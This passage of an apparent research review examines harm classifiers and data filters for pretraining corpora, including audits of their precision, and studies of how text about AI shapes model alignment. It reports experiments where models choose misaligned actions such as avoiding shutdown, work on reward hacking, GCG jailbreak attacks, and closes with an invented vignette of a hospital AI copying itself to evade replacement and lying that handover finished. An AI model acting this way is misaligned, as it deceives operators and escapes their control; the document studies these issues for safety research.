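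Larger chunks also help. The released classifier, gte-large, used 2,048-token chunks, so the same article would need only five. If the error rate per chunk stayed at 1%, the chance of a wrong flag would fall to 5%.

The chunk rule adds to an existing bias toward higher harm scores. The rubric uses the highest applicable level, the training loss favours unsafe labels, and the final score is the higher of two. With each choice, the scorer misses fewer harmful texts but flags more harmless ones. Keeping only text that scored 0 would therefore leave fewer long documents and less text about politics, religion, crime and medicine than in the original corpus.

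### Training only on text that scored 0

Maini and colleagues trained one model on such a collection and another on the unfiltered data. The filtered model did about as well on standard benchmarks, averaging 42.7% against 42.8%. It was slightly better at science questions but worse at grade-school mathematics, scoring 5.7% against 7.0%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 34.6% against 35.2%. These benchmarks show little sign of lost factual coverage, though the researchers warn that training only on safe text risks a significant loss.

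The model trained on score-0 text was less safe than the unfiltered model. The researchers gave each model the same post-training, including examples of refusals, and then fine-tuned it on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals. The unfiltered model then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model trained on score-0 text complied with 43.8%. Adding rewritten versions of the milder unsafe text lowered the rate to 33.6%. Refusal dialogues lowered it to 25.1%, and essays explaining why certain acts are wrong lowered it to 20.0%.

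Maini and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe text if its training data contains none. This is plausible, but the score-0 filter removed much more than unsafe text. News reports, histories and medical pages often describe harm and condemn it or explain how to prevent it, and the rubric gives many of them a 2, 3 or 4. Losing these discussions may have hurt the filtered model more than losing the harmful material. A filter that removed only endorsements of harm would be a better test.

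In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, some of the same researchers (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trained models on safe-scored text and added the rewritten text and refusals at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Before any post-training, and with ordinary text generation, the models trained only on safe text were the least safe. This agrees with the earlier result but is weaker evidence about filtering, because those models had also seen none of the added refusals.

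The later results on knowledge are less consistent. In the experiment by Sam and colleagues, the model trained only on safe text scored 6.0% on TriviaQA, while the model with the added material from the start scored 12.7%. In the SafeLM experiment, the score-0 model did slightly better than the model with rewritten text, refusals and moral essays (34.6% against 33.3%). The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, and the effect of strict filtering on factual knowledge remains unclear.

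Removing only the worst-scored text has not clearly helped either, at least in post-training data. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used Qwen 3 8B with the SafeLM rubric to score Tulu 3, a collection of 939,343 example conversations and tasks. They removed the worst-scored 20% and fine-tuned three small models on the rest. They attacked each model with GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. With filtering, the attack's success rate went from 47.7% to 47.3% for a Qwen model, from 38% to 39% for a Llama model and from 48% to 46% for an Olmo model.

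This is weaker evidence about the rubric than it seems, because Reddy and colleagues chose at random among examples tied at the cutoff score. They removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of examples from subsets as different as mathematics, coding tasks and questions about tables. Such uniform rates suggest that the cutoff fell among examples with a score of 0. If so, the model had scored only about 5% of the collection above 0, and nearly three-quarters of the removed examples were chosen at random.

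Smaller cuts are therefore more informative. For the Llama model, removing 5% lowered the attack success rate from 38.0% to 36.3%, and removing 10% lowered it to 35.0%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 to 2 points, so the improvement may be real but is not well established. Removing 40% raised the rate to 43.0%.

### The audit on Dolma 3

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) needed to find harmful documents so that they could insert short comments into them. The comments would be in the first person, in the voice of an imagined assistant with good values, and were meant to teach a model those values during pretraining. They ran the released SafeLM classifier on about 1.15 trillion tokens of Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models, which took about 579 GPU-hours. They used only gte-large, without the Qwen scores that Maini and colleagues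 had combined with gte-base.

The classifier gave 77.4% of documents a 0, 9.7% a 1 and 8.2% a 2. The remaining 4.7% scored 3 or higher, the threshold that Minder and colleagues used for harmful text. They then had Claude Opus 4.6, a large Anthropic model, rescore samples of the flagged documents.

| Classifier's score | Share of documents | Share that Claude scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 85% |
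| 4 | 1.0% | 98% |
| 5 | 1.0% | About 97% |

The sample included 975 documents that the classifier had scored 5. Claude confirmed about 26 of them (2.7%) as severe and gave 61% a 0 or 1. The opposite mistake was rare. Claude gave a 5 to only three of the 1,000 documents that the classifier had scored 3 or 4.

These figures only set limits on the flag's precision, because a document that drops from 5 to 4 still counts as harmful at a threshold of 3. Of the documents scored 3, only 15% stayed at 3 or above. That share was between 2% and 100% for documents scored 4, and between 2.7% and 39% for those scored 5. If Claude's labels are correct, weighting each group by its size gives a precision between 10% and 38%, so most flagged documents were not harmful.

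Typical false positives included WHOIS lookups (public records of who registered a web address), lists of keywords for finding pirated files, spam written to attract search engines, source code, and safety data sheets, which explain how to handle hazardous chemicals.

Minder and colleagues kept the low threshold because a false alarm only added a harmless comment to a benign page, whereas a harmful page that the classifier missed received no comment. They were already adding comments to an equal amount of text that the classifier labeled benign, so that the assistant's voice would not appear only beside harmful material. Because the classifier's precision was low, the great majority of the commented documents were benign.

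The same threshold is harder to justify for removal. For comparison, Minder and colleagues trained a model that learned nothing from the flagged documents, which made up 5.5% of its tokens. In a test using moral dilemmas, this model and the unfiltered one both put learning and creativity first among their values, while models that had seen the comments throughout pretraining put truthfulness and justice first. Most of what this filter removed was harmless, so the result doesn't show that removing harmful text has no effect on values.

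The audit also didn't measure how many harmful documents the classifier missed, because both samples came from documents that scored 3 or higher. If just 1% of the other 95.3% of the corpus were harmful, the classifier would have missed harmful documents making up about 0.95% of the corpus. The harmful documents it did catch made up between 0.45% and 1.8%, so its recall would be between 32% and 65%. A random sample of about 4,000 low-scored documents, roughly twice as many as Claude scored in the audit, would be enough to estimate a miss rate of 1% to within 0.3 percentage points.

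### Base rate, rubric or corpus

The rarity of severe documents would by itself keep precision low. The two audit samples together suggest that about 0.04% of Dolma 3 is severe, or one document in 2,600, not counting any that scored below 3. The classifier wrongly gave a 5 to about 1% of all documents, which resulted in a precision of 2.7%. On a test set where one document in ten was severe, the same error rate would give a precision of about 85%, even if the classifier caught only half of the severe documents. The large number of completely benign documents among the false alarms is also less surprising given that the classifier placed 87% of the corpus at 0 or 1, and a random sample would have included an even larger share of benign documents.

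The base rate explains why a 1% error rate matters so much, but not why the classifier makes those particular errors. Some may come from following the rubric. WHOIS records often contain names, addresses and telephone numbers, and the rubric gives a 5 to personal information published without consent. Keywords for pirated films could count as promoting an illegal act. If GPT-4o-mini labelled similar pages as severe, the classifier learned its task correctly, and Claude disagrees with the rubric's definition. The rubric probably also accounts for many of the smaller downgrades, since a brief mention of crime or weapons earns a 3.

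The scores for source code and safety data sheets suggest that the change of corpus contributed to the errors. The classifier's safe examples were mostly FineWeb pages, and its harmful examples included thousands of short fragments from forums and comment sections. A file of code or a table of chemical hazards resembles neither, and it may use words such as "kill", "attack" or "fatal" in a technical sense. The loss weight makes this worse, because slight uncertainty about an unfamiliar document is enough to move its score away from 0.

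The base rate is the best-supported explanation, since it follows from the audit's figures. Two checks could distinguish between the other explanations. Having GPT-4o-mini score the 975 documents with the original rubric would show how many the classifier misclassified and how many are severe under that rubric. Having Claude score flagged pages from FineWeb would show whether the classifier is more accurate on the kind of text it was trained on.

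## Telling reports of harm from endorsements of it

The same sentence about driving a minority out of town can appear in a war correspondent's report of what a crowd shouted, in a reply that quotes a racist post to object to it, and in the writing of an agitator who means it. A scorer that relies on vocabulary will confuse depiction, discussion and endorsement. Only parts of the SafeLM rubric depend on whether the writer approves of the harm. Mendu and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, built their scheme around that distinction, but their scorers did worst on hate and ideology, the categories where the writer's approval matters most.

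### Five categories and three labels

Every page gets one of three labels in each of five categories of harm. "Safe" means the page has nothing to do with that harm. The other two labels distinguish pages that discuss the harm from pages that promote it.

| Category | Topical | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | Neutral documentation of extremism, criticism of violent ideologies | Promotion of ethnic hatred, endorsement of terrorism, targeted harassment |
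| Ideological harm | Analysis of conspiracy theories, reporting on misinformation | Health disinformation, radicalising material, pseudoscience |
| Sexual content | Clinical advice, artistic nudity, relationship education | Graphic exploitation, approval of non-consensual acts |
| Illegal activities | Drug policy, cybersecurity advice, ethical hacking tutorials | Guides to fraud, promotion of darknet markets |
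| Self-inflicted harm | Recovery programmes, clinical guidelines | Romanticised suicide, pro-anorexia communities |

One of the paper's Topical examples is an encyclopedia page on the history of American riots. One of its Toxic examples is about how to vomit without anyone hearing. It comes from a site called Soundproof Living, which a filter based on web addresses would probably miss.

To apply the scheme, the team wrote the Topical and Toxic Prompt (TTP), a set of instructions for GPT-4o with worked examples and a request to reason step by step. They tested it on 491 web pages. To choose these, they first used a deliberately loose prompt to narrow a million Common Crawl pages to about 50,000 with any connection to harm. They then drew a sample spread across topics and added some unrelated pages. Two experts labelled each page independently. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha,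 a measure similar to Cohen's kappa.

TTP then labelled three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Mendu and colleagues used 258,000 of them, leaving out most of the Safe pages, to train and test a distilled classifier called HarmFormer. (Their training, development and test set sizes add up to 281,000, so one of the figures must be wrong.) HarmFormer adapts Longformer, a language model for long documents. It has 149 million parameters and takes up to 1,024 tokens at once. It has five classification heads, small output layers that share the rest of the model, each of which labels a page Safe, Topical or Toxic for one category.

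### Where the two scorers fail

The table shows how well each scorer identified Toxic pages. The team checked TTP against the experts' labels, but checked HarmFormer against TTP's labels.

| Category | TTP precision | TTP recall | TTP F1 | HarmFormer precision | HarmFormer recall | HarmFormer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Ideological harm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
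| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Any category | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

HarmFormer does well on sexual content, where the vocabulary is usually enough to identify a page, and badly on hate and ideology, where critics and believers use the same terms. The overall F1 of 0.85 doesn't show this difference. It is probably higher than most of the category scores partly because a page flagged in the wrong category still counts as a correct flag.

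Most of HarmFormer's false positives were pages that describe a hateful statement or a violent incident without justifying it, which Mendu and colleagues call reporting pages. TTP also did poorly on hate and violence because of such pages, so HarmFormer was trained on labels that were already unreliable for them.

HarmFormer's errors compound TTP's. For hate and violence, TTP found 61% of the pages that the experts called Toxic, and HarmFormer found 44% of those that TTP called Toxic. If both rates held on the same pages, HarmFormer would find about 27% (0.61 × 0.44) of what the experts would flag, plus any pages it caught that TTP had missed. On self-inflicted harm, HarmFormer appears to outperform its teacher, with an F1 of 0.88 against 0.69, but its score measures agreement with TTP's labels, including the wrong ones. TTP's own score in that category is based on only 12 Toxic pages.

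TTP's figures may also overstate its performance, because the team repeatedly revised the prompt to improve its results on the expert-labelled set, although they say they kept some development pages separate.

### Comparison with other moderation tools

On the expert-labelled pages, TTP had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79, compared with 0.80 and 0.51 for Perspective. TTP's lead is mostly in recall, and much of it probably comes from covering more kinds of harm, since Perspective's training concentrated on hate, sexual content and bias. The comparison is weaker evidence that TTP is better at recognising harmless discussions.

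The team also used a public OpenAI test set of 1,680 short texts, 31% of them toxic. TTP had the best F1 (0.80), and HarmFormer scored 0.73. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.66 to 0.70, depending on how much guidance its prompt contained, and Perspective scored 0.66. HarmFormer's precision was only 0.64, against 0.82 for Perspective. This test has a single label for harm, so it can't show whether the Topical category works.

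TTP's accuracy also depends heavily on the model that runs it. With the same prompt, Google's Gemini 2 Flash had an F1 of 0.64 and the smaller Gemma 2 27B had 0.35. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 found only 3% of the Toxic pages. Mendu and colleagues expected poor results because they had tuned the prompt for GPT-4o. A developer who runs a published rubric on a different annotator model would need to test that combination.

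### How much of the web discusses harm

TTP's labels for the three million pages also give an estimate of how common each kind of text is. Each cell in this table gives the Toxic share and then the Topical share.

| Category | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% / 1.2% | 0.3% / 2.8% | 0.3% / 3.5% |
| Ideological harm | 0.2% / 0.7% | 0.5% / 1.6% | 0.6% / 2.1% |
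| Sexual content | 2.2% / 0.5% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 0.9% / 1.4% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% / 0.6% | 0.7% / 1.2% | 0.9% / 2.4% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% / 0.4% | 0.4% / 0.7% | 1.6% / 1.3% |
| Total | 4.1% / 3.4% | 2.1% / 6.8% | 3.9% / 10.6% |

C4 and FineWeb contain much less toxic sexual content than Common Crawl, and Mendu and colleagues attribute this to keyword filters. Those filters do little about other harms, and FineWeb has a larger share of toxic self-harm pages than Common Crawl. Most of the toxic self-harm pages across the three corpora concern extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts.

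Topical text is three times as common in FineWeb as in Common Crawl. Quality filters remove many shopping pages, which leaves a larger share of news, health and law. A filtered corpus therefore has a higher proportion of the pages HarmFormer is most likely to misjudge.

FineWeb has about 12 pages that discuss hate and violence (Topical) for every page that promotes them (Toxic). HarmFormer caught 44% of Toxic pages in its test. If it did the same on a million FineWeb pages and wrongly flagged 5% of the Topical ones, it would flag 1,320 of the 3,000 Toxic pages and 1,750 of the 35,000 Topical pages. Even if it flagged no Safe pages, only 43% of the pages it flagged would be Toxic.

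### Four passages about one attack

The following passages are invented. All of them concern mob violence against a minority, the marsh families, and use nearly the same phrase.

| Source | Passage | Label for hate and violence |
|---|---|---|
| News | Witnesses said the crowd chanted "Burn them out" before it set fire to three shops. Two people from marsh families died. | Topical |
| History | Pamphlets blamed the marsh families for the failed harvest of 1911. By June, mobs had burned them out of the old quarter. | Topical |
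| Fiction | "Burn them out," said Tomas, and handed his brother the torch. He had not felt so warm all winter. | Unclear |
| Incitement | The marsh families have robbed us for long enough. Burn them out. Meet at the bridge on Friday. | Toxic |

Three of these are easy to label from the definitions. The novel is harder because the Topical label covers documentation, criticism and education, the Toxic label covers promotion and endorsement, and the scene does none of these. Tomas enjoys the attack, and the novelist may expect readers to be appalled without ever saying so. One annotator could choose Topical because the author endorses nothing, and another Toxic because the only attitude in the passage is pleasure. A separate label for depiction would cover the scene, though a scorer would still have to tell a novel from propaganda written as a story.

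Long quotations cause a different problem. Suppose the history book reprints one of the pamphlets in full over several pages. At HarmFormer's limit of 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words, a piece from the middle would contain only the pamphlet's text. It would be reasonable to label that piece toxic, but wrong to label the book that way. Shorter pieces make this more likely. To run Perspective on web pages, Mendu and colleagues cut them into pieces of 500 characters, perhaps 80 words, and kept the highest score. Doubling the limit of their own model, HarmFormer, from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised its F1 slightly, from 0.83 to 0.85.

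Even when text is clearly framed as a quotation, the person quoting it may endorse it, as when someone posts the pamphlet under the heading "What they don't want you to read."

### Use and mention

Philosophers of language distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to counterspeech, meaning posts that answer hateful or false claims. The paper uses 1,826 pairs of harmful statements and replies. In one pair, a post calls a COVID vaccine an experimental gene therapy and the reply rejects that description. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words.

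The researchers first asked models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. GPT-4, the most accurate of the three, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When asked whether each text was itself hateful or false, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9% of the replies to hate and 10% of those to misinformation. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of the replies to hate, and a hate-speech classifier trained on ToxiGen flagged 24%.

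The two kinds of error tended to occur together. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had mistaken mention for use, and 4.5% of the others. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that mistaking mention for use leads to the wrong flags. That is plausible, but some replies may be hard to interpret, which would produce both errors.

Quotation marks, the clearest written sign of mention, did not help. Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 flagged 25% of those with quotation marks and 10% of those without. The researchers attribute this to people quoting word for word when the original is especially harsh. The percentages for replies with quotation marks are consistent with a group of only 20 posts, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

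Models made fewer mistakes when a reply condemned the claim in strong words such as "fake" or "lies". The encyclopedias, court reports and good newspapers in pretraining data usually describe hateful claims calmly, so a scorer that relies on open disapproval will misjudge these sources more often than it misjudges angry rebuttals.

Better instructions reduced the errors. Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition of the distinction, a reminder that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, some examples and a request to reason step by step. False alarms fell from 8.9% to 1.6% on hate and from 10.2% to 4.2% on misinformation. GPT-4 also caught slightly fewer of the hateful statements, 77.6% instead of 80.0%. TTP uses similar techniques and still has trouble with pages that report harm, so the improvement may not carry over fully from short replies to whole web pages.

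Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur as a friendly or defiant name for themselves. Teaching a scorer about quotation would not help it recognize these uses as harmless. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on three slurs and found that it flagged reclaimed uses of two of them at high rates. The model assigned nearly the same mix of hazard categories to reclaimed and derogatory uses, with hate the most common by far.

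Scorers that depend on wording also miss polite endorsements. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), the small chat model OLMo-2-7B failed to flag a statement that public schools should exclude disabled children. The statement contains no slurs or swear words. On the same benchmark, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items.

### Intent and usable detail

A text's attitude to harm is also separate from how much the text would help someone cause harm. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked models three separate questions about the same text: whether its wording was offensive, whether its author was promoting harm, and whether it contained methods or details a reader could copy.

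For the reference labels, GPT-4.1 rated each text from 0 to 10 on six properties without seeing the questions, and fixed rules turned the ratings into answers. If h is how far the text concerns harm, a is how much it approves or urges, and n is how neutral or critical the author's stance is, then

harmful intent: h > 3 and a > 3 and a − n > 2

If s measures procedural steps and d measures concrete detail, then

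usable detail: h > 3 and (s > 4 or d > 4)

The first rule counts a text as endorsement only if its approval exceeds neutrality by some margin. The second rule does not consider attitude. The novel's torch scene would still be hard to rate for approval, but its level of detail would be rated separately.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, one of the four models in the test, often failed to distinguish the two questions. Depending on the dataset, it got both right for 59% to 99% of texts when the answers were the same, but for 17% to 53% when they differed. One text was a request for ways to kill someone without getting caught, which shows intent but contains no instructions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B flagged it on both questions. On the question about wording, the models flagged too many mild, joking or quoted words.

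People also find some of these judgments difficult. Five annotators labelled 200 of the texts, and pairs of them agreed 71% of the time on intent and 83% on usable detail. Their majority answers matched the rule-based labels for 84% of texts on intent and 98% on usable detail, so the intent labels are less certain.

### Whether neutral text is safe to train on

Removing only Toxic pages would cut FineWeb by 3.9%. Removing Topical pages as well would cut it by up to 14.5%, including pages on suicide prevention, drug policy and the history of political violence. Some evidence suggests that this broader filter would harm a model's safety as well as its knowledge, since Maini and colleagues found that a model trained only on the cleanest text complied with more harmful requests than one trained on unfiltered text.

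The main objection is that a neutral description can teach the same thing as an approving one. Mendu and colleagues list ethical hacking tutorials as Topical, although a tutorial for security staff may explain the same break-in as a guide for criminals. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) therefore filtered by content, sending documents with blocked terms such as "pathogen" to a classifier and removing those with knowledge that was a proxy for expertise in biological threats. A neutral virology paper can contain such knowledge, which would be just as useful if the author disapproved of weapons. For this kind of harm, a score for usable detail is more relevant than a score for intent.

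False claims raise a related difficulty. TTP gave the label Topical to a passage that reports a researcher's "findings" that microwaves damage DNA and can lead to cancer. The writer may not endorse the claim, but nothing in the passage corrects it. Even an explicit correction might not stop a model from believing a false claim. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on synthetic documents that presented false facts as true, each with a notice at the top saying that the document was meant to make models believe something false. The notices weakened the models' belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. This result may overstate the danger of ordinary reporting, because apart from the notice, the documents asserted the claim throughout, while a news report can make clear in every paragraph that it isn't endorsing the claim.

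Training texts that only discuss a behaviour can also affect how a model behaves. Reward hacking means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discussed this tendency in Anthropic's Claude without demonstrating it. This training could increase or decrease reward hacking. Anthropic published the work as preliminary, and it concerns descriptions of an AI system's own conduct, so it may not extend to reports of human violence.

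Mendu and colleagues also measured how models respond to Topical text in a prompt. Their benchmark, HAVOC, has 10,376 snippets from web pages, each cut at a point chosen to invite a toxic continuation. Six base models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters completed the snippets, and TTP judged the results. The models produced toxic text after 76% of Toxic openings and 12.3% of Topical ones, only slightly more than the 9.6% for Safe ones. The overall rate was 26.7%. These figures are imprecise because TTP makes errors. In one example from the paper, it labeled as Toxic a continuation praising a doctor who lacked the know-it-all attitude of some colleagues.

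HAVOC measures the effect of a prompt, so it gives little evidence about what a model learns from Topical pages during pretraining. Mendu and colleagues left training on their filtered data for future work. A direct test would compare three models trained on the same amount of text: one on the full corpus, one on the corpus without Toxic pages, and one on the corpus without Toxic or Topical pages.

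## Labelling documents for values and for how they portray AI

Before a model learns to answer as an AI assistant, it trains on many stories, essays and news reports about AI systems, including plenty in which those systems lie to people or attack them. Tice and colleagues tested whether such text makes a model more likely to choose bad actions when it answers as an AI. A scorer for this kind of text has to find documents about AI and judge how they portray it. Many of those documents contain nothing a harm rubric would flag.

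### Four models that differ in their text about AI

Tice and colleagues trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models. One was trained on the ordinary corpus and another on the same corpus with most of the text about AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary corpus plus model-generated documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. In one set of these documents, AI systems act in misaligned ways, going against what their developers or users intend, for example by deceiving an overseer. In the other set, AI systems behave well in similar situations.

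The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. The misaligned action usually had some practical appeal, such as letting the AI avoid a shutdown. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 from a textbook. The added documents covered only the situations in the article questions, so the textbook questions test whether an effect extends to other situations. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

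| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

Each row comes from one training run. The researchers varied the prompt in eight ways but lacked the budget to repeat the training, so it is unclear how much the rates would differ between two runs on the same data. The largest differences between rows are probably too large to be due to chance.

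They also persisted after identical post-training. With a prompt describing the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the ordinary corpus chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with documents about well-behaved AI. The model trained with documents about misaligned AI also chose it less often than the ordinary model, which is hard to explain if models simply imitate the AI systems they read about.

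### A blocklist with two rules

The filter was a hand-written blocklist. Its first rule covers general discussion of AI and flags any document containing one of 221 terms. These include the names of AI companies and safety organisations, fictional machines such as HAL 9000, and technical terms such as "LLM" and "transformer". The second rule covers negative portrayals of intelligent non-human entities. It flags any document containing both one of 128 words for these entities (such as "AI" or "robot") and one of 336 negative terms (such as "kills" or "dangerous"). Together the rules flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data.

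The second rule does not require the negative term to describe the entity, or even to be near it. A magazine article that mentions a robot vacuum cleaner on one page and a dangerous road on another would match. So would a report on robot football, because the negative nouns include "goals". One of the 20 most common triggers was "MI" together with "risk". "MI" presumably stands for machine intelligence, but it is also a standard medical abbreviation for heart attack, so some of these documents were probably about cardiology.

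Tice and colleagues deliberately favoured recall over precision, and they warn that the list is probably unsuitable for training production models. They checked it on 529 documents they had labelled themselves, of which 230 showed misaligned AI or other intelligent beings in conflict with humans. They aimed to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. Catching all 230 in a fresh random sample would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 1.3%, at 95% confidence. These documents were not such a sample, because the researchers designed the list around them and found many by searching for science-fiction terms or looking on a forum that often discusses AI safety. The list would be more likely to miss a story about a scheming machine if the story used none of the usual vocabulary.

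The paper does not report precision, but some of the flagged documents are clearly not negative portrayals. One is a news report about a Pentagon advisory board's public meeting on the ethics of military AI, illustrated with a robot that finds land mines. Another is an essay that praises AI for helping to diagnose cancer, then lists six kinds of AI that developers should avoid.

Keyword searches of news archives can return many articles that are not about AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, searched 12 English-language news outlets for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found 48,201 articles. They then had GPT-4o name three central topics for each article and kept the 8,924, fewer than one in five, that had AI among the three. Some of the discarded articles were about Air India. The topic filter also makes mistakes, with an F1 of 0.85 on 100 hand-labelled articles,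 but it requires an article to be about AI, not merely to mention it.

### Why the filter cannot identify the cause

Filtering lowered the misalignment rate by 14 points on the article questions and 18 points on the textbook questions. Because the filter changed several things at once, this result doesn't establish that negative portrayals of AI had been raising the rate. The filter removed favourable and neutral text about AI along with the negative text. It also removed pages on science, software, ecology and military affairs, many of which probably had little to do with AI. To keep the corpus the same size, the researchers replaced the removed documents with repeats of others, so the model was trained on 453.5 billion unique tokens in a 500-billion-token run.

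Any of these changes could have contributed. A model trained on little text about AI may answer a question about an AI system as it would a question about a trusted employee, and so choose the responsible action. In that case, neutral text about AI might raise the misalignment rate as much as hostile text does. The second rule also matches words such as "manipulates", so the filtered corpus may contain less text about bad conduct of any kind.

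The added documents are better evidence that portrayals matter. The sets of good and bad examples cover the same situations, with roughly 2,800 documents per article question, and differ mainly in which action the AI takes. The resulting models were 42 points apart on the article questions and 34 points apart on the textbook questions. But most of that gap comes from the good examples. Adding bad examples raised the rate by only 6 points on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook questions. The ordinary corpus may already have contained so many negative portrayals that more made little difference, or negative portrayals may matter less than positive ones.

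The good examples also reveal a weakness in the blocklist. Many of them describe an AI that considers a misaligned action, explains what is wrong with it and chooses the aligned one. Such a document would almost certainly contain an entity word and a negative term, so the blocklist would remove the kind of text that reduced misalignment most. In a further experiment, adding the good examples to the filtered corpus worked slightly better than adding them to the ordinary corpus in most settings, but the advantage largely disappeared after post-training.

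Labelling how each document portrays AI would allow a cleaner test of whether negative portrayals make models misaligned. Researchers could remove only the negative portrayals from one model's training data, the same number of tokens of neutral text about AI from a second's, and equally negative text about other subjects from a third's. If only the first model became less misaligned, negative portrayals would be the likely cause. Training each model would take about 20,000 GPU-hours, which Tice and colleagues price at $35,000, so many research groups could afford it.

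*Social Priors* (2026) used a similar control in a study of text about how people treat one another. To separate the subject from its emotional tone, the researchers generated two further sets of documents, about good and bad fortune, in which chance or nature caused everything that happened. A judge model checked each document against four criteria, including whether any person's action had caused or relieved the outcome. It passed 19,440 of the 24,000 documents about good fortune and 17,787 of those about misfortune. But some version of "there was no one to blame" appeared in 64% of the misfortune documents and 14% of the others. A model could learn from a difference like this, which scoring documents one at a time would not reveal.

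### Citing a constitution

Minder and colleagues wanted their model to learn values of every kind, so they wrote a constitution of 35 articles in six domains: dignity and rights, harm and safety, honesty, relationships, wellbeing, and governance. Each article describes what affirms a value and what violates it. For example, protecting personal data affirms privacy, and publishing someone's private details violates it. None of the articles is about AI, so a story in which an AI deceives its operators would come under the same honesty article as a story about a dishonest accountant.

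An annotator model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, read the constitution and part of a document, then wrote the comment to insert there. Comments that touch on one of the values cite the article by number. The model annotated 51.4 million documents, using about 13,000 GPU-hours.

The citations mostly record the topic, although they look like value labels. The instructions required a citation whenever a theme appeared, even in fiction, journalism or a harmless mention. Comments on a murder in a detective novel, a court report and a text that glorifies killing should therefore all cite the article on physical safety. Only the wording of the comment shows whether the text affirms or violates the value. The model also saw only the text before a randomly chosen point, so its comment could miss a condemnation that came later.

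The project also used a numerical rubric, but to score the comments rather than the documents. A judge model, Kimi K2.5, scored each comment from 1 to 5 on relevance, specificity, use of the constitution, and voice and tone. It accepted a comment if the scores averaged at least 4 and none was 2 or lower. A brief comment saying that nothing is at stake in a recipe would score highly.

To calibrate the judge, six of the paper's co-authors wrote 120 reviews of 83 comments. Over about 50 revisions of the judge's prompt, its agreement with them rose from a kappa of 0.37 to 0.55. By the end, the judge and the reviewers made the same accept-or-reject decision about 80% of the time. A kappa of 0.55 and 80% agreement together imply that chance alone would produce agreement about 56% of the time.

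The 0.18 gain in kappa is uncertain, because kappa could differ by about 0.13 between runs of the same prompt. Choosing among 50 noisy results also tends to favour prompts that scored well by chance. Minder and colleagues were aware of this and tested changes one at a time, ignored small differences in results and set aside a quarter of the reviewed documents, which would be about 20. They also describe the calibration figures as illustrative, because they were still adding reviews and revising the guidelines.

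The judge later accepted 95.4% of Qwen's comments on a test pool of 5,000 documents, but this figure does not measure how many documents had the right value labels. The closest check on the labels is the score for use of the constitution, because the judge marked a comment down for failing to cite a relevant article. However, the judge itself decided which articles were relevant.

To validate the citations as document labels, people would have to mark, for each article, whether a document affirms the value, violates it or only mentions the subject. Rarer articles would require more reading. If an article applied to one document in 200, people would have to read about 20,000 randomly sampled documents to find 100 examples.

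### Five questions about one passage

Both projects suggest that a value rubric should have separate questions for the text's subject, who acts, what they do, whether the text presents those actions approvingly, and whether it is fiction. The following passage is invented.

> The scheduling system on Ward 6 had orders to hand over to its replacement at midnight. At 11:58 it copied itself to the pharmacy server and reported that the handover was complete. Nurse Adeyemi, who found the copy in March, thought it was the best colleague she had ever had.

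| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the text about? | An AI system in a hospital |
| Who acts? | The AI system |
| What does it do? | Evades its replacement and lies about it |
| Does the text approve? | Apparently, since the only opinion in it is the nurse's praise |
| Is it fiction? | Probably, though the passage alone cannot settle this |

A single score would hide most of this. A sentiment scorer would probably rate the passage as favourable to AI because it ends with praise. A misconduct scorer would rate it as unfavourable because the system deceives its operators. The blocklist would probably miss the passage, since it has no obvious word for an AI and no obviously negative term.

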